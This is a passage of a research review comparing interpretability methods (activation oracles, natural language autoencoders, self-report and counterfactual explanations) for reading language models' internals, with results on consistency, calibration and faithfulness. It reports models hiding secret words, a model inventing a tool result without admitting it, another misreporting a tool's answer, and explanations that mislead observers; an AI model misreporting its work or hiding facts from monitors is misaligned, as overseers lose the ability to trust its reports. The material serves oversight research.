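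The team did not see the leak in released oracles, which had been trained on more kinds of task, and attributes it to the narrow training of its own oracles. Denamganaï notes that nobody has released an oracle for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the rate of under 5% for that model also comes from a narrowly trained oracle and is weak evidence about oracles with the broad training that Karvonen and colleagues recommend. Further training can also harm oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) documents blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles.

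### The lighthouse keeper

For the prediction task, the team gave each model prompts such as "Write me a story about a lighthouse keeper". They used greedy generation, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt led to a single story. The team used another model, GPT 5.4 mini, to write questions about each story. Some were general, such as what the characters were called, and others were specific to the story, such as whether the lighthouse was old. The team balanced the questions so that no one answer dominated across prompts. Self-report and the oracle had to answer from the prompt, before the story was generated.

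In the story printed in the post, Eli keeps the old Lighthouse of Stormy Point, which has guided ships for over a century. He is sensitive to light and almost blind. One night a storm catches a ship. As its distress signals grow fainter, a young woman with a lantern, the daughter of a shipwrecked sailor, appears at the foot of the stairs. Eli shelters her and later cares for children who come to the lighthouse during storms.

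A method that predicted an old lighthouse, a storm or a ship would be correct here, but so would many people who had never seen the model's activations. Eli's eyesight and the woman's lantern are much harder to guess, so predicting them correctly would be far better evidence that the method had access to something inside the model. Other predictions are hard to score. For example, if a method predicted that the keeper would save a ship, a judge would have to decide whether the ship in distress is the one that was wrecked, which the story never makes clear.

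The team tested self-report with and without training on story questions. It also tested a trained oracle and an untrained version, in which it inserted the activations into the original model and asked the same questions. Training improved both methods slightly. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the trained oracle did about as well as trained self-report. On Gemma 2 9B, a released oracle also matched trained self-report approximately, after further training on the stories. On Qwen 3 8B, trained self-report did best, and the released oracle did poorly without story training. Bai concludes that inserting activations is not useful for long, open-ended predictions of this kind. That seems right for these stories, because a self-reporting model reads the prompt and computes its own activations from it, so the oracle receives little that the model lacks.

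It is less clear what training taught the models. Bai worries that models may succeed on a task like this by learning narrow rules that link prompts to answers, without any general self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives this worry some support, since training in that study improved models' predictions about single prompts but did not improve their knowledge of their broader tendencies.

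### What the untrained oracle knew

The untrained version of the oracle had not been taught to interpret inserted activations, yet it scored well enough that the team called the result surprising. It may have been able to read the activations a little because they came from the same model. But the questions also contain information. Someone who hears only "Is the lighthouse old?" knows that the story has a lighthouse and can guess that fictional lighthouses are usually old. Balancing the answers across prompts prevents a model from scoring well by always saying "yes", but not by making a good guess from each question.

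*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raises the same difficulty for earlier benchmarks, on which a verbalization method can do well without access to the target's internals. Donnelly and colleagues used an oracle to predict which prompts would make their trained model write §. They measured its success by the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that produces § scores above one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance. With the best of 18 ways of reading out an answer in each case, the oracle's median over four datasets was 0.632, compared with 0.580 for the same model without oracle training. On one of the datasets, the oracle's performance was indistinguishable from chance.

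Three runs of each story question would show how much of the score comes from the activations: one with no activations, one with activations from a different prompt, and one with the right ones. Only the improvement from the second run to the third is evidence that the oracle is reading the activations. Bai's comparison of trained and untrained oracles measures how much the training helped, but training can help just by making a model better at guessing what stories contain.

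### Forecasts taken from NLA descriptions

NLAs are not trained to predict anything, but readers may well take their descriptions of a story prompt as forecasts. The team used the released NLA to collect descriptions at every token of the prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge model extracted predictions from these descriptions, and the team removed those that only restated the prompt. Of the rest, 60.8% matched the story Qwen then wrote. For descriptions at only the last two tokens of the prompt, the figure was about 62%.

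Bai interprets this result as evidence of some predictive ability, but also as a warning, because almost 40% of the predictions were wrong. The warning is sound, but the predictive ability is harder to establish because the study has no baseline for how often such predictions would match any story on the same subject. If 55% of them also matched a lighthouse story by an unrelated model, for example, the NLA would have removed (60.8 − 55)/(100 − 55), or about 13%, of the baseline's errors. The small difference in accuracy between all tokens and the last two is another reason for doubt. The model has processed the whole request only at the end of the prompt, so descriptions that drew on a plan for the story should be clearly more accurate there.

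The team next tried to compare the NLA with the other methods on the same questions, but the NLA itself determines what its descriptions cover. A judge found that the descriptions left over 95% of the benchmark questions unanswered. The NLA would score below 5% if unanswered questions counted as failures, and it scores 60.8% if they are excluded. Neither score can be fairly compared with those of methods that answer every question.

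So the team did the reverse and turned the NLA's predictions into questions for the other methods. Self-report answered 44.3% of these correctly without training and 47.7% with it, compared with 20.1% and 27.3% for the oracle. Trained self-report and the trained oracle must therefore have given different answers to at least 20.4% of the questions (47.7 minus 27.3), since their answers differ whenever only one is right. On the original benchmark, too, each made correct predictions that the other missed, though training both on the same task increased the number of correct predictions they shared.

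How bad these scores are depends on the form of the questions, which Bai does not give. With four options each, chance would be 25%, so the trained oracle would be close to guessing and self-report well above it. If the questions were yes-or-no and repeated the NLA's claims ("Will there be a storm?"), answering "yes" every time would score 60.8% and beat every method. The question set also favours the NLA because it covers only subjects from the NLA's descriptions.

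The post therefore has numbers to support its finding that methods disagree with one another, although their size is hard to interpret. It also has numbers to support its finding about tasks. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the NLA recognised almost no evaluations but got most of its forecasts right, even though it is meant to explain rather than predict. The claim that no method is consistent with itself has less support, because the post doesn't report how often answers changed when someone repeated or reworded a question. Its evidence is mostly that methods got some details of a story right and others wrong.

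### One story as the truth

Greedy generation gives each question a single correct answer, and Bai defends it as a way to avoid subjective judgements about which features of a story a method should be able to predict. But it tests methods against only one of the many stories the model might have written. Suppose that with ordinary random sampling the model would put an old lighthouse in 70% of its stories, but the greedy story has a new one. A method that correctly identified the model's tendency would answer "old" and be marked wrong.

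It is also unclear how much of the story exists in any form when the model has read only the prompt. Under greedy generation, the prompt determines the whole story, but working it out takes hundreds of steps, and the activations at the prompt need not contain the result.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, studied how far ahead such information reaches. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each, and used another model to divide the stories into 23,355 events. Each event got one or more labels, according to whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the story's world. They then used a simple classifier to predict the labels of later events from the model's activations at the end of each event.

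The classifiers did better than the base rates for at least four events ahead. But when Jung and colleagues trained similar classifiers on the text of the story so far, the classifiers trained on activations significantly outperformed them only for the next event. Beyond that, the activations may contain little that a good reader could not infer from the text.

Eli's story has several events before the woman with the lantern arrives. If the models in Bai's study resemble these larger ones, their activations at the prompt probably contain very little about her, so a method could read them correctly and still fail to predict her. This is only a rough guide, because Jung and colleagues looked at broad types of event, not details such as names. A more informative benchmark would sample perhaps 50 stories for each prompt and measure how often each feature, such as an old lighthouse, appears. It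 could then separately score the features that nearly all the stories share, which a method has a reasonable chance of predicting.

### Two descriptions of one activation

Some of the disagreement in Bai's study could arise because the methods received different inputs. Denamganaï gave two of the methods, an activation oracle and an NLA, the same activations from 93 WildChat conversations. The activations came from Gemma-3-12B, a larger relative of Bai's Gemma model. The oracle received one general request, "Describe this text." A judge model then split each output into short concepts and marked whether the other output supported them.

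The overlap was small. The NLA's text did not support 71% of the oracle's concepts, and the oracle's text did not support 84% of the NLA's. In the conversations Denamganaï inspected first, the oracle described the topic, while the NLA described the format and plan of the coming reply.

Part of this comes from length. The oracle's outputs contained 4.1 concepts on average and the NLA's 12.4. If each concept can support only one other, about two thirds of the NLA's concepts would be unsupported even if every oracle concept appeared in the NLA's text, so the 84% figure is less striking than it looks. Length doesn't explain the 71% figure in the same way, but that figure still measures lack of support, not contradiction. "The user asks about trademarks" and "the reply will be a numbered list" do not support each other, but both can be true.

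Other results in the study suggest that both texts did contain real information about the conversation. When a judge had to pick out which conversation an account described, the NLA's text closed 77% of the gap between a baseline that used text from another conversation and a perfect score. The oracle's text closed 60%. Telling a true account from slightly altered versions was harder, and the NLA's text closed 26% of the gap and the oracle's 19%. The oracle might do better with specific questions, since the general request was not among its training questions. The layer Denamganaï used was also not among those the oracle had trained on, but at one of the layers from its training, its text closed less of the gap (47% and 8% on the two tasks).

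Denamganaï also compared the methods in a hint setting, where Gemma answered multiple-choice questions and some of the hints changed its answer. In other prompts, the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A simple classifier could use the activation just before the answer to tell the two cases apart, ranking a random pair correctly 87% of the time on one set of questions and 76% on another. None of the NLA's 630 descriptions mentioned a hint. Judges who read them gained at most 8% over the baseline, and judges who read the oracle's text gained at most 5%. The two methods have little else in common, but both left out a fact that the activation contained.

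### Telling the explanations apart

Bai gives three explanations for the disagreement: different parts of one computation, different mechanisms behind one behaviour, and weak grounding. More than one may be true, and each predicts a different result in experiments that the team did not run.

If the methods describe different parts of one computation, giving them the same part should bring their answers closer together. Denamganaï's comparison does this for the oracle and the NLA, and most of the difference remains. But the location of the activation also matters, since the oracle's answers at two different layers agreed about as little as its answers did with the NLA's. A fuller test would ask the oracle about each claim in an NLA description of the same activation. That would separate contradictions from differences in subject, which counting shared concepts cannot do.

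The idea of different mechanisms draws on research suggesting that models do some tasks, such as arithmetic, with a "bag of heuristics", or many partial rules that work side by side. Researchers could test this by disabling each supposed mechanism in turn. If both methods are right, disabling each mechanism should change the behaviour as the corresponding statement implies.

The result of such a test can depend on the model. Jung and colleagues found that activations in both OLMo and Gemma predicted whether the next event would change a relationship between characters. As each model wrote, they then added or subtracted the direction their classifier had found in its activations. In OLMo, at one of the higher strengths, adding the direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In Gemma, both adding and subtracting lowered the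 share at high strengths, and much of the text became incoherent. A method can therefore detect information that is present in an activation without finding anything that controls the behaviour in a simple way.

Differences in the parts or mechanisms involved can explain why two methods make different mistakes, or why an NLA description is about something else entirely. But a wrong answer about Eli's lighthouse is still wrong, because greedy decoding produces only one story.

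Researchers can test how often answers are weakly grounded by swapping in activations from another prompt. Weakly grounded answers should stay much the same and be right about as often. The untrained oracle's score and the answer about the "specific layer" both suggest that this would be partly true of Bai's oracles. Self-report is harder to test this way, because swapping activations would disturb the model that has to answer. The nearest equivalent is Binder and colleagues' comparison, with a second model answering the same questions about Qwen's stories.

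## Asking the same method again

Bai's study left open how consistent each method is with itself, but other researchers have measured this. They keep the model and its input the same and vary something that should make little difference, such as the wording of the question, the random sample, the token position or the training run that produced the verbalizer.

### Rewording the question

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but Qwen recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo wanted to know whether a released activation oracle could detect the recommendation before Qwen wrote it, and first tested the oracle on 16 responses where the answer was known, using activations from the words in which Qwen recommended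 walking. When Jo asked "What answer is this model going to give?", the oracle got 2 of the 16 right. It got 7 right when asked "What is the model recommending?" and 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

Only the question changed. A researcher who had tried just the first wording would have concluded that the oracle couldn't read the recommendation. Jo argues that a negative result from an oracle is weak evidence unless the same wording has passed this kind of check.

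But the third question also names the answer as one of its two options. An oracle that ignored the activations and picked at random would average 8 out of 16, and would get 11 or more about one time in ten. Jo therefore checked the oracle's default answer by asking it the same question with activations from eight unrelated prompts, on subjects such as philosophy and recipes. It answered "drive" in 19 of 23 clear cases. At that rate, it would answer "walk" only about 3 times in 16, so 11 is fairly good evidence that the activations contributed. By the same reasoning, an answer of "drive" from this oracle is very weak evidence. The samples are small, and they all concern one question to one model.

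A closed question can therefore improve an oracle's score in two ways, which can't be told apart from the score alone. It can draw out information by showing the oracle what kind of answer to give, or it can offer a likely answer for the oracle to repeat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted the scores of their own oracles by about 10%. In one of their examples, the open version asked why the assistant had given its answer, while the closed version asked whether it had done so "out of ethical concern", a complete explanation that the oracle only had to agree with. This is one reason they give more weight to an NLA's unprompted descriptions, such as a mention that the user is Russian, because no question suggested them.

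Researchers can cancel some of these habits. Donnelly and colleagues asked their oracle whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asked again with the options reversed. Suppose the activation shifts the oracle's answer towards "evaluation" by an amount m, and the oracle also favours whichever option comes last by an amount b. The original order gives m − b and the reversed order gives m + b, so the average is m. Averaging removes the effect of order, but not a general preference for the word "evaluation", which would be the same both times. Detecting that preference requires a test on unrelated activations, like Jo's.

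Rewording a question can also move an oracle's threshold for answering "Yes" without affecting the information behind its answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance. But when they scored each case by comparing the probabilities the oracle gave to "Yes" and "No", a random sycophantic case scored above a random ordinary one 83% of the time. They found that this ranking was much less sensitive to wording than accuracy was. Some of the inconsistency in yes-or-no answers therefore comes from the oracle's threshold.

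### Twenty answers to one question

An oracle that samples its answers may give several different ones to the same question. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied whether agreement among these answers shows when the oracle is right. They used the secret-word task from Karvonen's study with four oracles, for Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each oracle was tested on 20 target models, each hiding a different word. With 100 prompts to each target (such as "Hint me") and three questions to the oracle, each method of measuring confidence had 6,000 samples per oracle. The targets never write their words, so without the activations the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 targets and no method could be right more than 5% of the time.

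Confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, Torrielli and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. An oracle could get a low error by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence, but this wouldn't help anyone choose between its answers. They therefore also measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four oracles.

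| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Correct answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |
| The probability of the label "very high" | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| The probability of the answer itself | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Agreement among twenty answers | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |

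The confidence numbers the oracles wrote were useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. For a target hiding the word "blue", the Qwen oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer, while agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

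When the oracle had to answer in free text, agreement was the most dependable measure because its calibration error stayed moderate on every oracle, though it was not always the lowest. For example, the probability of the answer was better calibrated than agreement on Gemma-2-9B but much worse on Qwen3-8B.

Agreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 0.3, the Gemma-2-9B oracle's most common answer was right 22% of the time and the calibration error was 0.613. At 1.75, it was right 20% of the time and the calibration error was 0.040. The oracle was no more accurate at the higher temperature, but its answers varied more, so agreement fell to about the level of its accuracy. Someone who sees 18 of 20 answers agree therefore can't assume a 90% chance of being right without first testing the temperature on cases with known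 answers. Torrielli and colleagues found that five known secret words were enough to choose a good temperature.

Agreement can also help filter out wrong answers. On a similar secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. Accuracy was 46.6% without the filter and 94.3% with it, but only 19.4% of the items passed. The filter discarded roughly three in five of the correct answers, and about 1% of all items passed with a wrong answer.

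For the last row of the table, Torrielli and colleagues calculated the probability the oracle gave to each of the 20 candidate words instead of letting it write freely. This raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. In nearly all the free-text mistakes, the oracle had named none of the candidates and had written "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing at all, often copying a word from the question. When none of twenty free answers named the secret word, scoring the candidates still found it 23–30% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. Generic words like "secret" take up probability that would otherwise go to the right word, so the activation can contain the answer even if the oracle never writes it.

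Unlike Jo's closed question, this one reveals very little about the answer, because it uses the same list of twenty words for every target. But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden behaviour won't have such a list. All four oracles also use the training recipe of Karvonen and colleagues, and other recipes may give different results.

### Neighbouring positions

An NLA describes one activation at a time, so a reader can also check whether a claim in one description appears again at the next token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, on ordinary text such as a passage about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims that could be checked against the passage, then judged whether the passage supported each claim and how specific the claim was. A claim might concern the theme (records of the Joseon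 dynasty), a named entity (a historical figure called Jungjong) or a detail such as a quotation.

Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. The researchers then ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often each claim made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The judge made some mistakes but was generally reliable.

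An example from Lek and colleagues suggests why recurrence helps. The source text explained that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the performer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. A single NLA description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. It was right each time that the theme was somebody's real name, but the name kept changing, probably because the activation didn't specify it well enough and the verbalizer had to guess. Neighbouring activations come from almost the same text, so what they really contain should show up repeatedly in their descriptions, while guesses will often vary.

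However, some true claims appear at only one position. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them on versions of the model with secret words. The descriptions named the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. A reader who trusted only recurring claims would probably have dismissed the word. In another test, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool, and sometimes invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention that the result was invented.

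To see how far each signal spread, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over windows of different widths before giving them to the NLA. Wider windows made the secret word steadily harder to recover. For the invented results, widening the window helped until it extended past the invented passage. The amount of recurrence to expect therefore depends on what the reader is looking for.

A description's position can be informative. When a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum, the model reported its own answer without mentioning the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception in the descriptions at the token where the model misreported the tool's answer, but not at earlier tokens. They took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

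Their evidence on recurrence covers only claims about the input text, as they acknowledge. If ten descriptions in a row include the claim that the model suspects a test, we can't check that claim against the input text. The same rule may well hold for such claims, but nobody has shown that it does. The ten descriptions are also far from independent, because one verbalizer produced them all from very similar activations.

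### Rewriting the description

Fraser-Taliente's team found that reconstruction got slightly worse when NLA descriptions were paraphrased, shuffled or translated, and that this loss did not grow during training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) ran similar tests on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The original descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

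| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

Like the tests on Claude, these results rule out a code that depends mainly on exact wording. They also show that the reconstructor uses the meaning of the content words, and to some extent their order. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had shuffled whole bullet points, which does much less damage than shuffling individual words.)

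To test how much the details matter, Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative without changing the rest of the description. The score dropped by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of them. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive, and changing claims one at a time could also miss details that matter in combination. Invalid edits can inflate the result. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor made them about a third of the time, mostly by also rewriting the surrounding text, and this made the share of claims that mattered look about seven times larger.

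Dingeto found codes at the level of meaning, which paraphrasing cannot detect, in small artificial models. The models were trained on stories built from templates, so every fact was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description put her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94. Replacing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while replacing the correct name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor had learned to rely on false words, as it did in all five runs with the standard training.

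Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately. In the parts of the story that carried a code, the original reconstructor depended on 53–89% of the words tested. The new one depended on only 8–23%, but still relied on the true claims. This is a stronger test than paraphrase because the new reconstructor could not have learned the verbalizer's private conventions. The models were tiny and their stories used a small vocabulary, so the result does not show that released NLAs contain such codes. Dingeto has a simpler explanation for the released Qwen NLA, which is that most of the missing details aren't in the activation.

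### Training the verbalizer again

If an NLA's descriptions come from the activations, a second NLA trained for the same model should produce similar ones, even from a different starting point. Zhang and Turner, who gave an NLA a warm start on false statements, also tried stranger warm starts. In one, they ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but it disappeared within 100 of the roughly 780 steps of reinforcement learning. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did. This is probably because the descriptions had a limited length, and words that are the same for every activation take up space that could hold information useful to the reconstructor.

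Training removed what was irrelevant to the activation but did little to remove what was false. The share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08% at the start of this training to 0.7% at the end, while the normal NLA's share fell from 21% to 7.6%. The quality of the starting summaries therefore has a lasting effect. These experiments used one small model and less training data than the released NLA.

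Researchers disagree about whether further training generally makes descriptions less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims for Claude. Lek and colleagues reran the recipe on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Their reruns had high error rates, similar to those of the released NLAs. For Gemma-3-12B, a judge found that the source text did not support 83% of the released NLA's claims and 78% of the new one's. Some of these claims could still be true of the model, because the text so far would not support even a correct statement about what the model expects to come next. Denamganaï notes that a description with many false claims can still identify the right conversation if its true claims distinguish that conversation from others.

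Bazzani and Mossing trained three NLAs for each recipe, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. The outcome of their test for invented results varied so much between seeds that they did not use it to compare recipes. An auditor usually has only one NLA for a model. If that NLA gives no sign that the model knew it was inventing a result, an NLA trained with a different seed might have given one.

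The length of an NLA's training matters too. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen for immediate answers to mathematics problems and checked whether the NLA's descriptions mentioned a plausible technique. Such mentions became more common early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. An auditor could therefore learn more about the model's calculations from an earlier version of the same NLA.

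### Errors that repeat

Repeating a test reveals answers that change when nothing relevant has changed, but it cannot reveal an error that occurs every time. Suppose an oracle answers "secret" 50% of the time and gives the right word 30% of the time. With more samples, the most common answer becomes more likely to be "secret", so a majority vote is right less often than a single answer. In the study by Torrielli and colleagues, voting made almost no difference. On Qwen3-8B, the most common of twenty answers at a temperature of 1.0 was right 40% of the time, against 41% for one answer without random sampling. Agreement among the answers helped show which ones to trust, but did not correct the wrong ones.

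Jo's first question also failed very consistently. In an earlier version of the test, Jo took five votes on each of the 16 responses, and for 10 responses at least four of the five votes contained no answer. Anyone measuring only repeatability would have given the oracle a good score.

Dingeto found that the errors in NLA descriptions are similarly persistent. Having a judge pick the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Some errors even recur across models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used an NLA to describe the difference between the activations of an original model and those of copies that each hid a secret word. Wrong words were rare, except for "book" and "song", which came up for many copies that were hiding a different word. A generic self-report can be just as stable as these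 errors.

A method can also be consistently wrong because it only reconstructs the nearby words and reasons from those. Bauer and colleagues test for this by giving the oracle activations from exactly the same tokens in different earlier contexts. Two solutions to a problem might both end with "so the answer is 12", for example, one after a calculation and the other after a hint. The activations at those words can differ because the model has processed everything before them. A good oracle should be able to tell the two cases apart, but one that merely recovers the final words would describe them the same way however often someone asked. Bauer and colleagues report that their new training methods significantly improve performance on this test.

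The reverse test keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran identical text through three copies of a model, each with a different secret word. An NLA trained only on the original model gave three different answers, which it could not have done just by reconstructing the text.

These tests still need repeated samples for comparison. If two descriptions of the same activation differ 30% of the time and descriptions from two different contexts differ 35% of the time, most of the apparent sensitivity to context is noise.

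## Changing the input and checking what the explanation predicted

One way to catch a repeated error in a model's explanations is to work out what an explanation implies for an altered prompt, run the model on that prompt and compare the result with the prediction. This tests whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour. For example, if a model's explanation for rejecting a job applicant is his degree, changing the degree should change the decision.

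### Editing the text and asking again

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ran an early version of this test on five open chatbots. In one example, they asked Meta's Llama 2 70B whether a candidate was a good fit for a senior software job, and it answered no. They then asked it to make an edit of five words or fewer to the candidate's CV that would change its answer to yes. It replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. When they gave it the edited CV in a new session, it answered yes. The new session is necessary because, if the request for an edit is still in the conversation, the model may answer yes only to be consistent with that request.

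Researchers also asked models to list the words they needed in order to answer, or to black those words out themselves. In both cases, a model passed if it answered "unknown" once the words were gone.

No kind of explanation worked for every model and task. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, rewriting the text worked best for Llama 2, listing words for Mistral, and blacking out words for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's rewrites passed reliably only on film reviews, and its word lists only on two of the other three tasks. Rewording the requests made little difference to its results, so a researcher who tried one kind of explanation on one task could have repeated the test many times and found a stable result that did not hold for other tasks or kinds of explanation.

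Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it passes their test, but passing shows only that the explanation matches the model's behaviour. They concede that a model could pass without knowing anything about itself if it imitated people well enough when classifying and editing. A model could also pass by blacking out the whole text, which would explain nothing, though they did not see this happen. Failures are hard to interpret too, since a differently worded request might have succeeded.

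Human approval of an explanation is a poor substitute for this test. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on two classification tasks. The models' explanations could agree with human judgement without fully reflecting the models' decisions. Asking the models to rewrite the input so that their decision would change could give better explanations, provided that researchers fitted the prompt to the task and checked that each rewrite did change the decision.

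Larger models are much better at writing such edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own answer 4% of the time, compared with 89% for the largest model. Across all the tests, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

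They also measured how many of the edits fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. In one version of the test, the models first listed the important words and then edited only those. For the two largest Qwen models, this brought the edits closer to the human annotations on both tasks, but the edits changed the models' answers less often. On film reviews, the share of the largest model's edits that changed its answer fell from 94% to 83%. Listing words first can therefore make an explanation look more sensible to a reader even though it predicts the model's behaviour less well. The effect on how often edits changed the answer was mixed across the smaller models.

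An edit that changes the answer may also reveal very little about where the model draws the line. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants who earn less than £40,000. Asked to edit a rejected application so that it would be accepted, the model could raise the applicant's income from £38,000 to £500,000. The edit would work, but it wouldn't show that the threshold is near £40,000. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports a trade-off between edits that work and edits that are small. By default, models tended to write edits that worked trivially. They did not try to predict their own answers first, and telling them to do so did not significantly help.

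Tests that use film reviews have a similar weakness. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change the answer of almost any competent classifier, so a model that suggests this edit has shown little about itself in particular. In a harder test, someone else chooses the edits, and researchers check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers.

### Predicting answers about a slightly different person

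Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran such a test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, with 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave, and explained its answer. Another model, the predictor, saw the question and the first model's answer, then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different person, once without the explanation and once with it.

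The questions came from seven datasets. Six were tables of records about people, and the seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. The team turned each record about a person into a short paragraph and paired it with another record from the same table that differed in at most two features. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs. The team preferred existing records to invented ones because changing one feature can produce a person who could not exist, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

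Their score, *normalised simulatability gain*, is the quantity g defined earlier, the share of the predictor's errors that an explanation removes. They average accuracy over five predictors before calculating it. For Qwen3-32B, average accuracy was 71.18% without explanations and 81.44% with them, so

g = (0.8144 − 0.7118) / (1 − 0.7118) ≈ 0.356

The explanations removed 35.6% of the errors. Across the 18 models, the reduction ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The smallest models did badly, but beyond a few billion parameters, size made no consistent difference. The reduction was 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

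Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. To estimate how many, the team sampled two models repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always gave each model's most common answer. Its gain would have been 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, so randomness accounts for only a minority of the remaining errors.

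The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Explanations removed 42.8% of the errors on diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain was −30.4%.

### Where the gain comes from

The size of the gain depends partly on the predictor. Without an explanation, all five predictors expected the answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b expected a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% of the time with it. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often even without an explanation, and judging by their accuracy figures, their gain was about 23%, compared with 34% for Qwen3-32B. Some of the benefit may therefore come from discouraging weak predictors from expecting a change, which a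 generic explanation might do just as well.

In one test, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet on her low salary and junior position given her age and education. When given an altered record with a longer time at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's response to the altered record when they had that model's own explanation, but were wrong when they had the other's.

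Overall, the models' own explanations helped predictors more than another model's explanations did in every family, by between 1.7 percentage points for Gemma and 4.3 for GPT-5. This was true even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access. But the substituted explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, depending on the family, so most of what the predictors learned could have come from any capable model justifying the same answer.

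They also counted explanations as highly misleading when all five predictors got the altered question wrong after reading them. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and 6 to 9% for the proprietary models tested. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a self-driving car continuing ahead and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may be hard to predict anyway. The GPT-5.2 case is clearer because its second answer contradicts the principle it gave for the first.

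### People gain confidence more than accuracy

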